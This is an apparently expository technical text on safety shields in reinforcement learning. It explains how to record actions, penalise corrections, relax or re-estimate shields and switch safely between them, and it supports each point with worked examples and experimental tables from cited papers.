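Recording only the executed action can leave a policy repeatedly proposing an action that the shield blocks. Suppose the corridor robot uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, and "right" in cell 2 starts with a Q-value of 30, perhaps left over from training without the shield. All other Q-values start at 0, and the shield replaces every blocked action with "left". No record contains "right" in cell 2, so its Q-value stays at 30. This error also inflates other Q-values, because Q-learning values each state by its highest Q-value.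 The estimate for "stay" in cell 2 settles at 29, above its true value of 24.5 but still below 30. The robot therefore keeps proposing "right", the shield keeps executing "left", and the robot earns an average of 2.0 per step instead of 2.5. If the records contain the proposed action, the Q-value of "right" falls to 23.6, the true value of "left", and "stay" becomes the robot's best choice.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, because a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the association between an action and its reward. This keeps the estimates for safe actions accurate, but the corridor example shows that the learner also needs a record of the blocked proposal, or a rule that excludes blocked actions when selecting the highest Q-value.

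The state recorded for the learner also matters, because some shields have a memory. The water tank shield, for example, must track how long the valve has held its present setting. If the learner's state leaves this out, the shield will sometimes accept and sometimes replace the same proposal in the same recorded state, and the learner can only average over the two cases. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the learner the shield's state as an additional input. Their argument that learning still converges relies on this and on a fixed replacement rule.

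### Why on-policy and off-policy learners need different records

An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. A record of "left" in cell 2 gives correct information about "left" whether the policy or the shield chose it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore note that an engineer can treat the shield as an expert and record its actions for the algorithm to learn from.

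An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, needs records of what the current policy proposes. Many of these algorithms give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities. They then adjust the scores in proportion to the average of

$$(R - \bar R)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the return after the recorded action $a$, $\bar R$ is the average return, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the scores. The formula is correct only if the policy $\pi$ itself drew the recorded actions.

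For example, suppose a policy proposes "left" with probability 0.1, "stay" with 0.1 and "right" with 0.8, and the shield replaces "right" with "left". "Left" earns 1 and "stay" earns 2, so the average return is 1.1. The changes in the scores are proportional to these numbers:

| Action | Change if the proposed action is recorded | Change if the executed action is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "left" | −0.01 | −0.09 |
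| "stay" | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| "right" | −0.08 | 0 |

If the algorithm learns from executed actions, it attributes the low returns that followed proposals of "right" entirely to "left", and the score of "right" does not change. If it learns from proposed actions, it lowers the score of "right", which the policy chose too often.

Continuous actions make the mismatch worse. If a shield replaces every unsafe action with the nearest safe one, the executed action can be exactly at the safety limit in a large share of steps, even though a stochastic policy would almost never propose exactly that value.

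Krasowski and colleagues compared the four methods on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. On average, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average of the unshielded learners. This held for both random safe replacements and projection. Recording the executed action, or both actions, seemed to help only with projection and reduced performance with random replacements. These averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they do not show which method is best for each type.

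Recording the proposed action without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with random replacements, probably because projection often gives different unsafe proposals the same outcome.

### How projection removes the learning signal

Suppose an action is a single number, such as a speed, and the shield allows any speed up to 1. Projection turns proposals of 2 and 3 into 1, so both lead to the same next state and earn the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

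Aliasing causes trouble for algorithms that improve a policy by following a slope, or gradient. Let the return be $-(b-0.5)^2$, where $b$ is the executed speed, so that the best speed is 0.5. As a function of the proposed speed $a$, the return is

$$R(a) = \begin{cases} -(a-0.5)^2 & \text{if } a \le 1,\\ -0.25 & \text{if } a > 1. \end{cases}$$

The slope is zero at both $a=3$ and $a=2$, so a policy that proposes 3 gets no information that 2 is closer to a better action, and it stays at 3. Random variation in the proposals might help, but not much from this far away. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 3 in 100,000 proposals centred on 3 are below 1, compared with about 1 in 44 of those centred on 2.

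Subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared correction restores the slope. With weight $w$, the return above the limit becomes $-0.25 - w(a-1)^2$, whose slope is $-4w$ at 3 and $-2w$ at 2, so the policy moves down towards 1. The slope weakens near the limit, but by then random variation produces plenty of safe proposals. A constant penalty for every intervention does not restore the slope, because it lowers the return at 2 and at 3 by the same amount. A constant penalty can be enough when there is a finite list of actions, because a learner such as Q-learning compares their values directly and does not need a slope.

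Aliasing does no harm if the limit is the best safe action. If the return increased with speed, a proposal of 3 would already produce the best speed the shield allows, and the policy would have nothing left to learn in that state.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing can prevent learning entirely. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a safety filter that projected unsafe actions. Without a penalty on the filter's corrections, 4 of 10 training runs never learned the task. Their returns were between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into a single action, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole action range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. A penalty on squared corrections with a weight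 of 0.3 raised the returns of all four failed runs to between 134 and 137 and left the successful runs unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially.

Recording executed actions instead of proposals did not solve the problem. Kushwaha and Biron used an actor–critic method, in which a critic network estimates the value of the actions that the policy, or actor, proposes. A critic trained only on executed actions must still estimate values for the actor's unsafe proposals, but it has no data on them. On seven of eight test tasks, recording executed actions gave the same results as recording proposals. On the eighth, one of five runs with executed actions stalled at a return of 31, even with the penalty. Training was also about six times slower, because the filter had to correct the next action in every record that the critic learned from.

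### Putting the shield in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training an actor–critic method with projection. An engineer can treat the shield as part of the environment, as in the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The critic then learns the value of proposed actions. Alternatively, the engineer can make the projection the last stage of the policy, so that the critic learns only the value of safe actions. The training algorithm then has to calculate how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ affects the action that comes out of the shield:

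$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial b}\cdot\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action and $b$ is the executed action. In the speed example, $b$ stays at 1 for every $a$ above 1, so the middle factor is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

With several action dimensions, the middle factor is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. Suppose a shield limits a robot's forward speed to 1 and leaves its sideways speed free. The proposal (3, 0.2) becomes (1, 0.2), and the Jacobian is

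$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this rank-deficient Jacobian, the policy can still learn to improve its sideways speed but receives no information about its forward speed. If the shield also limited the sideways speed to 1, the proposal (3, 2) would become (1, 1), and every entry of the Jacobian would be zero.

When the shield is in the environment, the same loss of information would make a perfect critic flat, with the same value for actions 2 and 3. A real critic is a neural network that only approximates the values, and its errors can create a slope that happens to lead back to the safe actions. The Jacobian has no such errors, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more damage when the shield is in the policy.

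They also prove that the best attainable return is the same whether the shield is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, because the same proposals, corrections and rewards occur either way. For some algorithms, including A2C, they prove that every update is the same too. A2C is an on-policy algorithm that proposes actions at random and estimates the value of states but not of actions. Its updates depend on the probabilities of the proposed actions, the rewards and the values of the states, which are the same in both cases. The choice does matter for TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy proposes a single action in each state and whose critic estimates the value of actions.

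Markgraf and colleagues tested both algorithms on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum,
- keeping a drone in place in a vertical plane,
- steering a point around three obstacles to a goal,
- running a battery and a heat pump so that a building stays at the right temperature at low cost.

They trained each version seven times and tested penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. With the shield in the environment, they subtracted the penalty from the reward. With the shield in the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the Jacobian, so they tried two other remedies. One adds the squared correction directly to what the policy minimises, which accounts only for the current step. The other trains a second critic to predict the total of all future penalties for a proposed action. The table gives mean returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. Returns closer to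 zero are better.

| Task | Shield in environment | Same, with penalty | Shield in policy | Same, with direct penalty | Same, with second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the shield in the policy gave much lower returns on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved the results on every task. The second critic worked better where good performance and safety go together, as in balancing, because it can move proposals from the boundary of the safe set into its interior. The direct penalty worked better with obstacles, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary.

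On every task, the version with the shield in the policy, using its better remedy, did at least as well as the penalised version with the shield in the environment. But the weights were chosen using the same results shown in the table, so the reported gains from all the remedies are probably somewhat too large.

Achieving the better returns also took far more computing time. Training with the shield in the policy took about 3.6 times as long for the obstacles, 6 times as long for the pendulum, and 12 times as long for the drone and the building, because the projection has to be differentiated at each update. Adding a penalty to the reward took almost no extra time. An engineer with an existing training program would naturally start with the shield in the environment, since this leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

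### How a penalty changes what the policy learns

With a penalty of weight $w$, the learner no longer maximises the expected return $J(\pi)$ but

$$J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(r_t - w\,\lVert a_t - b_t\rVert^2\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $a_t$ is the proposed action at step $t$ and $b_t$ the executed one. This need not change the best policy. $J_w(\pi)$ is never higher than $J(\pi)$. Take a policy with the highest possible return behind the shield, and let it propose directly the actions that the shield would execute. The shield then leaves its proposals alone, the penalty is zero, and $J_w$ equals $J$. So the best attainable return is the same with and without the penalty, for any positive weight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but they point out that in practice the weight affects the resulting controller.

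One reason is that many policies have to explore during training, so they cannot propose an exact action. Suppose the return equals the executed speed, the maximum safe speed is 1, and the policy's proposals vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a penalty, the policy can raise its average far above 1 and let the shield reduce every proposal to 1. Penalising proposals above 1 pushes the average down, and a larger weight pushes it further. The average that maximises $J_w$ is about 1.05 with a weight of 1, 0.89 with a weight of 2 and 0.50 with a weight of 10. If an engineer then switches off the random variation for deployment, the controller trained with a weight of 10 runs at half the maximum safe speed.

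A learner that reduces its random variation over time can avoid part of this loss. But a large penalty can also dominate the reward early in training, so the policy learns to avoid corrections before it learns the task.

The results of Markgraf and colleagues show how much the right weight depends on the task and the algorithm. All of these policies were trained with the shield in the environment:

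| Task | Algorithm | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| pendulum | A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| drone | TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| drone | A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| obstacles | TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| obstacles | A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
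| building | TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| building | A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

On the pendulum task, A2C failed without a penalty, did much better with a penalty weight of 0.5, and lost most of that gain with a weight of 2. TD3 hardly ever triggered the shield on the same task, so there was almost nothing for the penalty to correct, and every weight lowered the return. On the obstacle task, where the shortest safe path runs along the limit, the return fell steeply as the weight increased. Differences of one or two points are not reliable because returns varied a lot between runs.

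A penalty does not always reduce the number of interventions either. In the task with obstacles, A2C triggered the shield about 57 times per run without a penalty and 100 times with a penalty weight of 1 or 2. A squared penalty is very small for a small correction, so a policy's total penalty can be low even if the shield corrects it at every step.

### A drone trained with three changes

The drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined a penalty with two other changes to training. They used PPO and recorded the proposed action, as an on-policy algorithm requires. The changes were:

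1. **Filtered actions.** At each step, the filter searched for a sequence of motor commands that would keep the drone within its limits and bring it to a state from which a simple controller could keep it safe. It then executed the first command of the sequence that needed the smallest correction.
2. **Penalised corrections.** The reward was at most 1 per step and fell as the drone moved away from its reference path. The researchers subtracted the squared correction multiplied by a weight.
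3. **Safe resets.** Before each training run, they drew a random starting state and asked the filter for a safe plan. If there was none, they drew another state.

They first tested every combination of the three changes in simulation, with a penalty weight of 1. Filtering the actions reduced violations during training to nearly zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Safe resets made learning much faster and raised the final return. Penalising corrections also raised the return and made the motor commands smoother. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations.

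The researchers then varied the penalty. For comparison, they trained policies without any of the three changes, some with a fixed penalty for each step on which the drone broke a limit. The returns below exclude penalties. The maximum return is again 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone. A lower number for command changes means smoother flight.

| Training | Return in simulation, filter on | Return in simulation, filter off | Command changes in simulation | Return on real drone | Command changes on real drone |
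|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| standard, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| standard, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | – | – |
| standard, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
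| three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 305.5 | 154.0 |
| three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | – | – |

With the filter on, a weight of 1 gave the highest return both in simulation and on the real drone. In simulation, its return was at most 3.4 points higher than those for weights of 0.1 and 10, while individual results had a standard deviation of about 14, so the exact optimum is uncertain. A weight of 100 gave a return about 5% lower than a weight of 1. Larger weights consistently made the commands smoother, so an engineer might accept a slightly lower return to reduce motor wear.

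The weight made a far greater difference when the researchers turned the filter off. The policy trained with a weight of 1 was the best with the filter on, but its average return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without it. It had learned to fly with the filter's corrections and could not follow the path without them. With a weight of 10, the average return did not change, but the results varied much more without the filter. The return does not measure safety, and every policy broke the limits in simulation without the filter, though larger penalties led to fewer violations.

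During training in simulation, the drone broke a limit in about 0.2% of steps with the three changes, compared with 67% to 83% under standard training. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Training for the real flights added noise and random changes to the drone's behaviour, and the violation rate was 11.9% with a penalty weight of 0.1, 6.3% with a weight of 1 and 2.7% with a weight of 10. A larger penalty can therefore make training safer when the filter is imperfect, because the policy less often proposes actions that the filter may fail to correct.

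### Choosing the weight

A reasonable starting point for a projecting shield is to record the proposed action and subtract a small penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared correction. The penalty lowered the return in several of the experiments above, so the engineer should also train one policy without it. The engineer should leave the penalty out of the return when comparing the policies, because otherwise a policy may score well only because it avoids corrections.

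A penalty weight from one system may be useless on another, because the size of a squared correction depends on its units. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians makes the penalty for the same correction about 3,300 times as large. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by dividing each correction by half the action's range before squaring it. They chose their weight of 0.3 on the pole-balancing task and used it for all the others.

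## Relaxing or updating the shield to gain performance

Training cannot improve a policy beyond the best behaviour its shield permits. If that behaviour is not good enough, the engineer has to change the shield. The engineer can check whether the shield is the limit by training a second policy behind a looser shield in simulation, where accidents do no harm. If the return hardly rises, the problem is probably in the training.

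### A more exact model of the same requirement

A shield for a continuous system treats all states in a box alike, so one dangerous state can make the whole box unsafe. The same thing happens in the corridor if a designer merges its six cells into three boxes of two. The box with cells 5 and 6 contains the pit. The box with cells 3 and 4 is also unsafe, because every action can take the robot from cell 4 to cell 5. In the box with cells 1 and 2, only "left" is certain to keep the robot inside. The best average reward falls from 2.5 to 1.5 per step, even though the corridor and the safety requirement haven't changed. Splitting the boxes again restores the reward to 2.5 and keeps the absolute guarantee.

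Splitting boxes never shrinks the safe region if the designer computes every possible move between the boxes, because an action that was safe for the whole box is safe for each of its parts. But splitting increases the computing time. Halving the sides of the boxes gives eight times as many boxes in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) computed shields for a wheeled robot with two position coordinates and a heading. Their finest grid had about four times as many boxes as their coarsest, and the preparation time rose from about 3 minutes to 19.

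A change of coordinates can take much less computation. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. If the grid is made of square boxes, those that overlap the obstacle are unsafe. The circular motion carries part of each neighbouring box into an unsafe one, which makes the neighbour unsafe too, and on a coarse grid this spreads until no safe box is left. Dividing the space by angle and distance from the centre avoids this, because the object's distance never changes and so a box further out cannot lead to one at the obstacle.

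To compute such a shield, the designer converts each new box back to the original coordinates, works out where each action leads, and converts the result forward again. During operation, the shield converts the current state and looks up its box. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones. They tested the method on three systems:

- a satellite that collects targets while avoiding obstacles,
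- the bouncing ball from the earlier experiments, with energy and velocity as coordinates,
- a cart that balances a pole and should stay near its starting point.

The scores below are for agents that learned in the original coordinates. Higher is better for the satellite, and lower is better for the other two.

| System | Coordinates | Boxes | Computing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satellite | original | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 0.786 |
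| satellite | transformed | 27,300 | 10 s | 1.499 |
| bouncing ball | original | 520,000 | 19 min | 37.6 |
| bouncing ball | transformed | 650 | 1.3 s | 36.6 |
| cart and pole | original | 900 | 0.5 s | 0.019 |
| cart and pole | transformed | 400 | 0.2 s | 0.001 |

The satellite's score almost doubled, probably in large part because the original shield had blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle. But neither shield was more permissive everywhere, and the results don't include a measure of variation between training runs. The ball needed only about 3% fewer hits, so the main benefit there was the smaller and faster computation.

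When the ball's coordinates were energy and position, every box came out unsafe, because those two values do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. For the cart, the researchers had no physical law to guide their choice of coordinates, so they ran the shield computation for only three steps on a coarse grid. They then fitted a curve midway between the resulting boundaries and used the distance from that curve as a new coordinate.

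### Accepting a higher risk

Raising the risk threshold $\varepsilon$ increases reward but weakens the guarantee, because it allows actions that failed the old requirement. A more exact model also allows extra actions, but these meet the old requirement.

In the delivery drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, raising the permitted risk over the next 20 steps from 0 to 0.03 or 0.05 let the shielded drone fly between the buildings instead of around them. It kept slightly further from the buildings than the unshielded drone, which learned the shortest and narrowest path, and it also received more reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. Most of the gain came from opening the path between the buildings, and a threshold of 0.03 was enough to do that. An engineer should therefore look for the lowest threshold that opens a useful route, since raising it further may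 add risk for little extra reward.

Pranger and Könighofer compared shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent slipped north or south with a probability of 0.1. Averaged over five runs, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell rarely with either shield. Here the ten times stricter threshold barely reduced performance, because the agent only had to stay farther from the lava.

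The thresholds in these two experiments are not comparable because the drone's shield limited the risk over the next 20 steps, while the grid-world shield limited the risk of ever falling into the lava. In both, the risks a policy takes at successive steps can still add up to more than the threshold.

Shortening the horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead, also relaxes the shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps with a threshold of 0.05. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of runs, as often as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 or more, it took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment,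 where the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the failure rate from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. A threshold therefore gives little information about safety unless the horizon is also stated.

Changing the threshold can be very quick. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates and stores the risk of every action once, so a new threshold only changes which actions count as safe. This makes it easy to try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest reward, so the people responsible for safety should set the maximum threshold before anyone sees the rewards.

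Könighofer and colleagues also mention shields that adjust the threshold during operation, for example by relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. Good performance is a weak reason to relax it, because a careful policy may leave the extra risk unused at first but learn to take it during later tuning. Tightening the threshold can leave the shield with no action it can allow. For example, if the lowest achievable risk in the current state is 0.04, the shield can allow an action at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.03.

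### Re-estimating the shield while the policy learns

Data can justify relaxing a shield that is cautious because its designer knew too little about the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts with no model. It builds a finite-state model from the agent's experience during training and regularly computes a new shield from it. The shield allows actions the agent has never tried, because blocking them would prevent the exploration needed to build the model. The method greatly reduced the number of accidents in training but could not rule them out.

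The 2026 paper on adaptive probabilistic shielding assumes more knowledge. The designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. As in the four-step example, the shield judges each action by its safest possible continuation, but it uses estimated probabilities. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest available. With the standard settings, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, the horizon was 100 steps and the margin was 0.01. The method repeats four steps:

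1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all steps recorded so far.
2. Compute a shield from the estimate.
3. Train the policy for 1,000 episodes. In 95% of steps, execute the allowed action with the highest Q-value. In the other 5%, execute a random action, even if the shield would block it.
4. Return to step 1.

Because step 3 includes random actions, training is not fully shielded. The researchers accepted this because a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. When they limited exploration to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two of the five the agent missed better ones. An engineer who cannot accept unshielded exploration on a real machine has to get the missing data another way, such as from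 a simulator or supervised tests.

In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations in training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. But it could greatly reduce reward. Near the gravity well, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of runs. With the true-probability shield, the agent earned 19.86 and failed in 4.5% of runs, and with the adaptive shield it earned 8.27 and failed in 3.9%. The adaptive shield used cautious estimates, which assume the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

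The policy can also bias the data the shield relies on, because it determines which states the agent visits. In a model of two aircraft on crossing paths, the agent found an imperfect route early on. The estimates for that route became precise, while rarely visited alternatives still looked dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the route even though a safer one may have existed. The final failure rate was 8.3%, above the threshold of 5%.

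The researchers also varied the number of episodes between updates. The table gives the average reward and failure rate of the final policy over 100 repetitions. In the first environment, an ant must get past a predator, and in the second, an agent must reach goals among sinkholes.

| Episodes between updates | Predator | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
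| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

No update interval was best in every environment. Frequent updates gave the highest rewards in the environment with sinkholes but worked badly in the one with the predator, perhaps because the first shields there were built from very little data and steered the agent away from useful routes.

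### Why a moving shield disrupts learning

The convergence result of Oh and colleagues treats the shield as part of the environment, which works only if the shield stays fixed. When the shield changes, the same proposal in the same state can lead to a different executed action, next state and reward. The learner's environment is then no longer one MDP with fixed probabilities, and the usual proofs do not apply.

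Suppose the corridor robot first trains behind a cautious shield that confines it to cells 1 and 2. In cell 2, this shield replaces "stay" with "left". If the discount factor is 0.9 and the learner records the actions it proposes, its Q-values for "stay" and "left" in cell 2 both settle at 15.5. The engineer then installs the most permissive shield, which allows "stay" in cell 2. The true values are now 24.5 for "stay" and 23.6 for "left", but the learner still values both at 15.5. If it happens to choose "left" each time, it never reaches cell 3 and never discovers that "stay" is now better.

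Loosening a shield therefore tends to leave Q-values too low, and tightening it tends to leave them too high. Overestimates correct themselves, as in the ledge example, but underestimates may persist, so the engineer should increase exploration after loosening a shield.

In the adaptive-shielding experiments, the reward dropped after the first shield update in three of the five environments, then recovered as the policy adapted. This update changed the shield greatly. Before it, almost every action had seemed too risky, so the shield had mostly allowed only the actions closest to the safest one.

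The convergence argument applies again once the shield stops changing, because the learner then trains on a fixed MDP and only its starting Q-values are unusual. An engineer should therefore freeze the shield at some point and continue training, with enough exploration and a learning rate still large enough to correct the old estimates.

### Certifying a new shield on fresh data

A shield computed from data needs a separate check, because the computation tends to select states that happened to look safe in that data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents an update method designed to address this problem. It assumes a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

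For a proposed safe region, the method estimates the probability that the system can stay inside for $N$ steps. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it replaces the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ with a cautious lower bound:

$$\ell(s,a) = \hat\theta \cdot f(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, and $\sigma(s,a)$ is large where there is little relevant data. The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the bound is. A state passes if some action gives a lower bound of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at the first step. An update then works as follows:

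1. The learner acts behind the current shield, and the method adds these steps to the "grow" data.
2. Using the grow data, the method starts with all permitted states and removes those that fail. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form a tentative region.
3. A separate run collects fresh "certification" data.
4. Using only the fresh data, the method tests the tentative region once. If every state passes, the new shield replaces the old one. Otherwise the old shield stays.

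For a single update, the chance that this test accepts an invalid region is at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence level. With $\eta = 0.95$ and ten updates, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most 50%. To lower that bound to 5%, each test needs a confidence level of 99.5%. Each test also needs its own data, because the search could adapt to a reused set.

The fresh data must come from a fixed policy that depends on neither the current learner nor the current shield. This is easy in simulation. On a physical machine, the policy that collects the data also needs protection. Using the current shield would break the independence, but the initial shield could be used because it existed before any data was collected.

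Hashimoto and colleagues add an optional rule that the new region must contain the old one, so that noise in the data does not shrink the shield. The rule also ensures that the current state is always in the new region. But if the old region was wrong, the rule prevents the method from correcting it.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. Over 30 training runs each, they compared shielded and unshielded versions of two learners, DQN and SARSA:

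| Learner | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| DQN, with shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA, with shield | 30 | 20 |

The shield removed all violations, but SARSA reached the goal less often, probably because the car needs speed to climb and the shield limited its speed near the edge of the region. The experiment did not include a fixed shield for comparison, so it does not measure what the updates contributed. The researchers also tuned by hand how cautious the bounds were. They describe repeated online updates as a practical template, with no guarantee unless each update is separately certified.

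### Handing over from one shield to another

Installing a new shield, even a correct one, is unsafe while the current state is outside the shield's safe region. Corsi and colleagues solved this problem for a robot whose safety requirement keeps changing as it moves and discovers obstacles.

Their method computes one shield in advance for each place where an obstacle could be. When the robot sees several obstacles, the method allows only the actions that all the matching shields allow. This can leave a state with no action, for example if one shield allows only "left" and another only "right". The method therefore repeats the usual shield computation on the remaining actions, treating such states as forbidden. Because each shield is the most permissive one for its obstacle, the result is the most permissive shield for all the obstacles, at the resolution of the grid.

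The robot cannot see beyond a certain distance, so each shield treats everything outside the visible area as forbidden. At each step, the method computes a shield for the new view and switches to it only if the robot's current state is in that shield's safe region. Otherwise, the old shield stays in force. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action if all obstacles are stationary. The old shield remains valid because it keeps the robot within an area it has already seen, which no obstacle can enter.

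The robot never hit an obstacle in 70 random navigation problems for each of three grids, though it sometimes got stuck. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. But each simulated step lasted only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot might have to stop or run on its old shield for several steps while the computation finishes. The robot may have moved by then, so the check has to use the robot's state at the moment of the switch.

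### A procedure for replacing a shield

The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Write down the safety requirement, the horizon and the risk threshold for the new shield. If any of them is weaker than before, get approval for the extra risk before measuring the reward.
2. Compute the new shield while the old one stays in force.
3. Check the new shield separately. For an absolute shield, confirm that every state in its safe region has an allowed action and that no allowed action can lead out of the region. For a shield estimated from data, use fresh data and divide the permitted chance of error among all planned updates.
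4. Just before the switch, check that the current state is in the new safe region. If the sensors are imprecise, check every state consistent with the reading. If the shield has a memory, such as the time since a valve last moved, set this correctly too.
5. If the state passes, replace the whole shield between two steps. If it fails, keep the old shield and check again at the next step. If the old shield is no longer valid, for example because its model turned out to be wrong, use an emergency fallback such as stopping.
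6. If the guarantee limits the total risk of a run, switch only between runs. Otherwise the policy may take risks under both shields that together exceed the limit.
7. Keep the new shield fixed, train the policy further, and compare its return and interventions with those of the old combination. Going back to the old shield is also a replacement, so repeat steps 4 to 6.

With absolute shields, this procedure keeps the system safe however often the engineer switches. The state is always in the safe region of the active shield, so the earlier proof by induction still holds. If the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor and the operator wants to confine it to cells 1 and 2, the looser shield stays active until the robot reaches cell 2. That shield allows only "left" in cell 3, which moves the robot to cell 2 in half of all attempts. Once the robot is there, the operator can switch to the stricter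 shield.

A larger system may never enter the new safe region under its policy alone. The engineer must then either use a temporary controller to steer it there under the old shield, or stop it and restart it from a state that both shields accept.

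## Whether the tuned policy can run without its shield

Once a policy is trained, an engineer may want to remove the shield to save computing time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports that runs of a simple navigation agent took 31 to 40 times as long when a shield checked every decision, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

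Some shields are available only during training, for instance because they plan ahead too slowly for the real machine. Others are too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) give the example of a shield that blocks states that are unfortunate but not dangerous to enter. They add that a policy without a shield is easier to analyse formally, because the analysis doesn't have to include the shield.

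### Why the guarantee does not pass to the policy

The proof for an absolute shield places no condition on what the policy proposes, because the shield has final control over every action. Without the shield, the system executes whatever the policy proposes.

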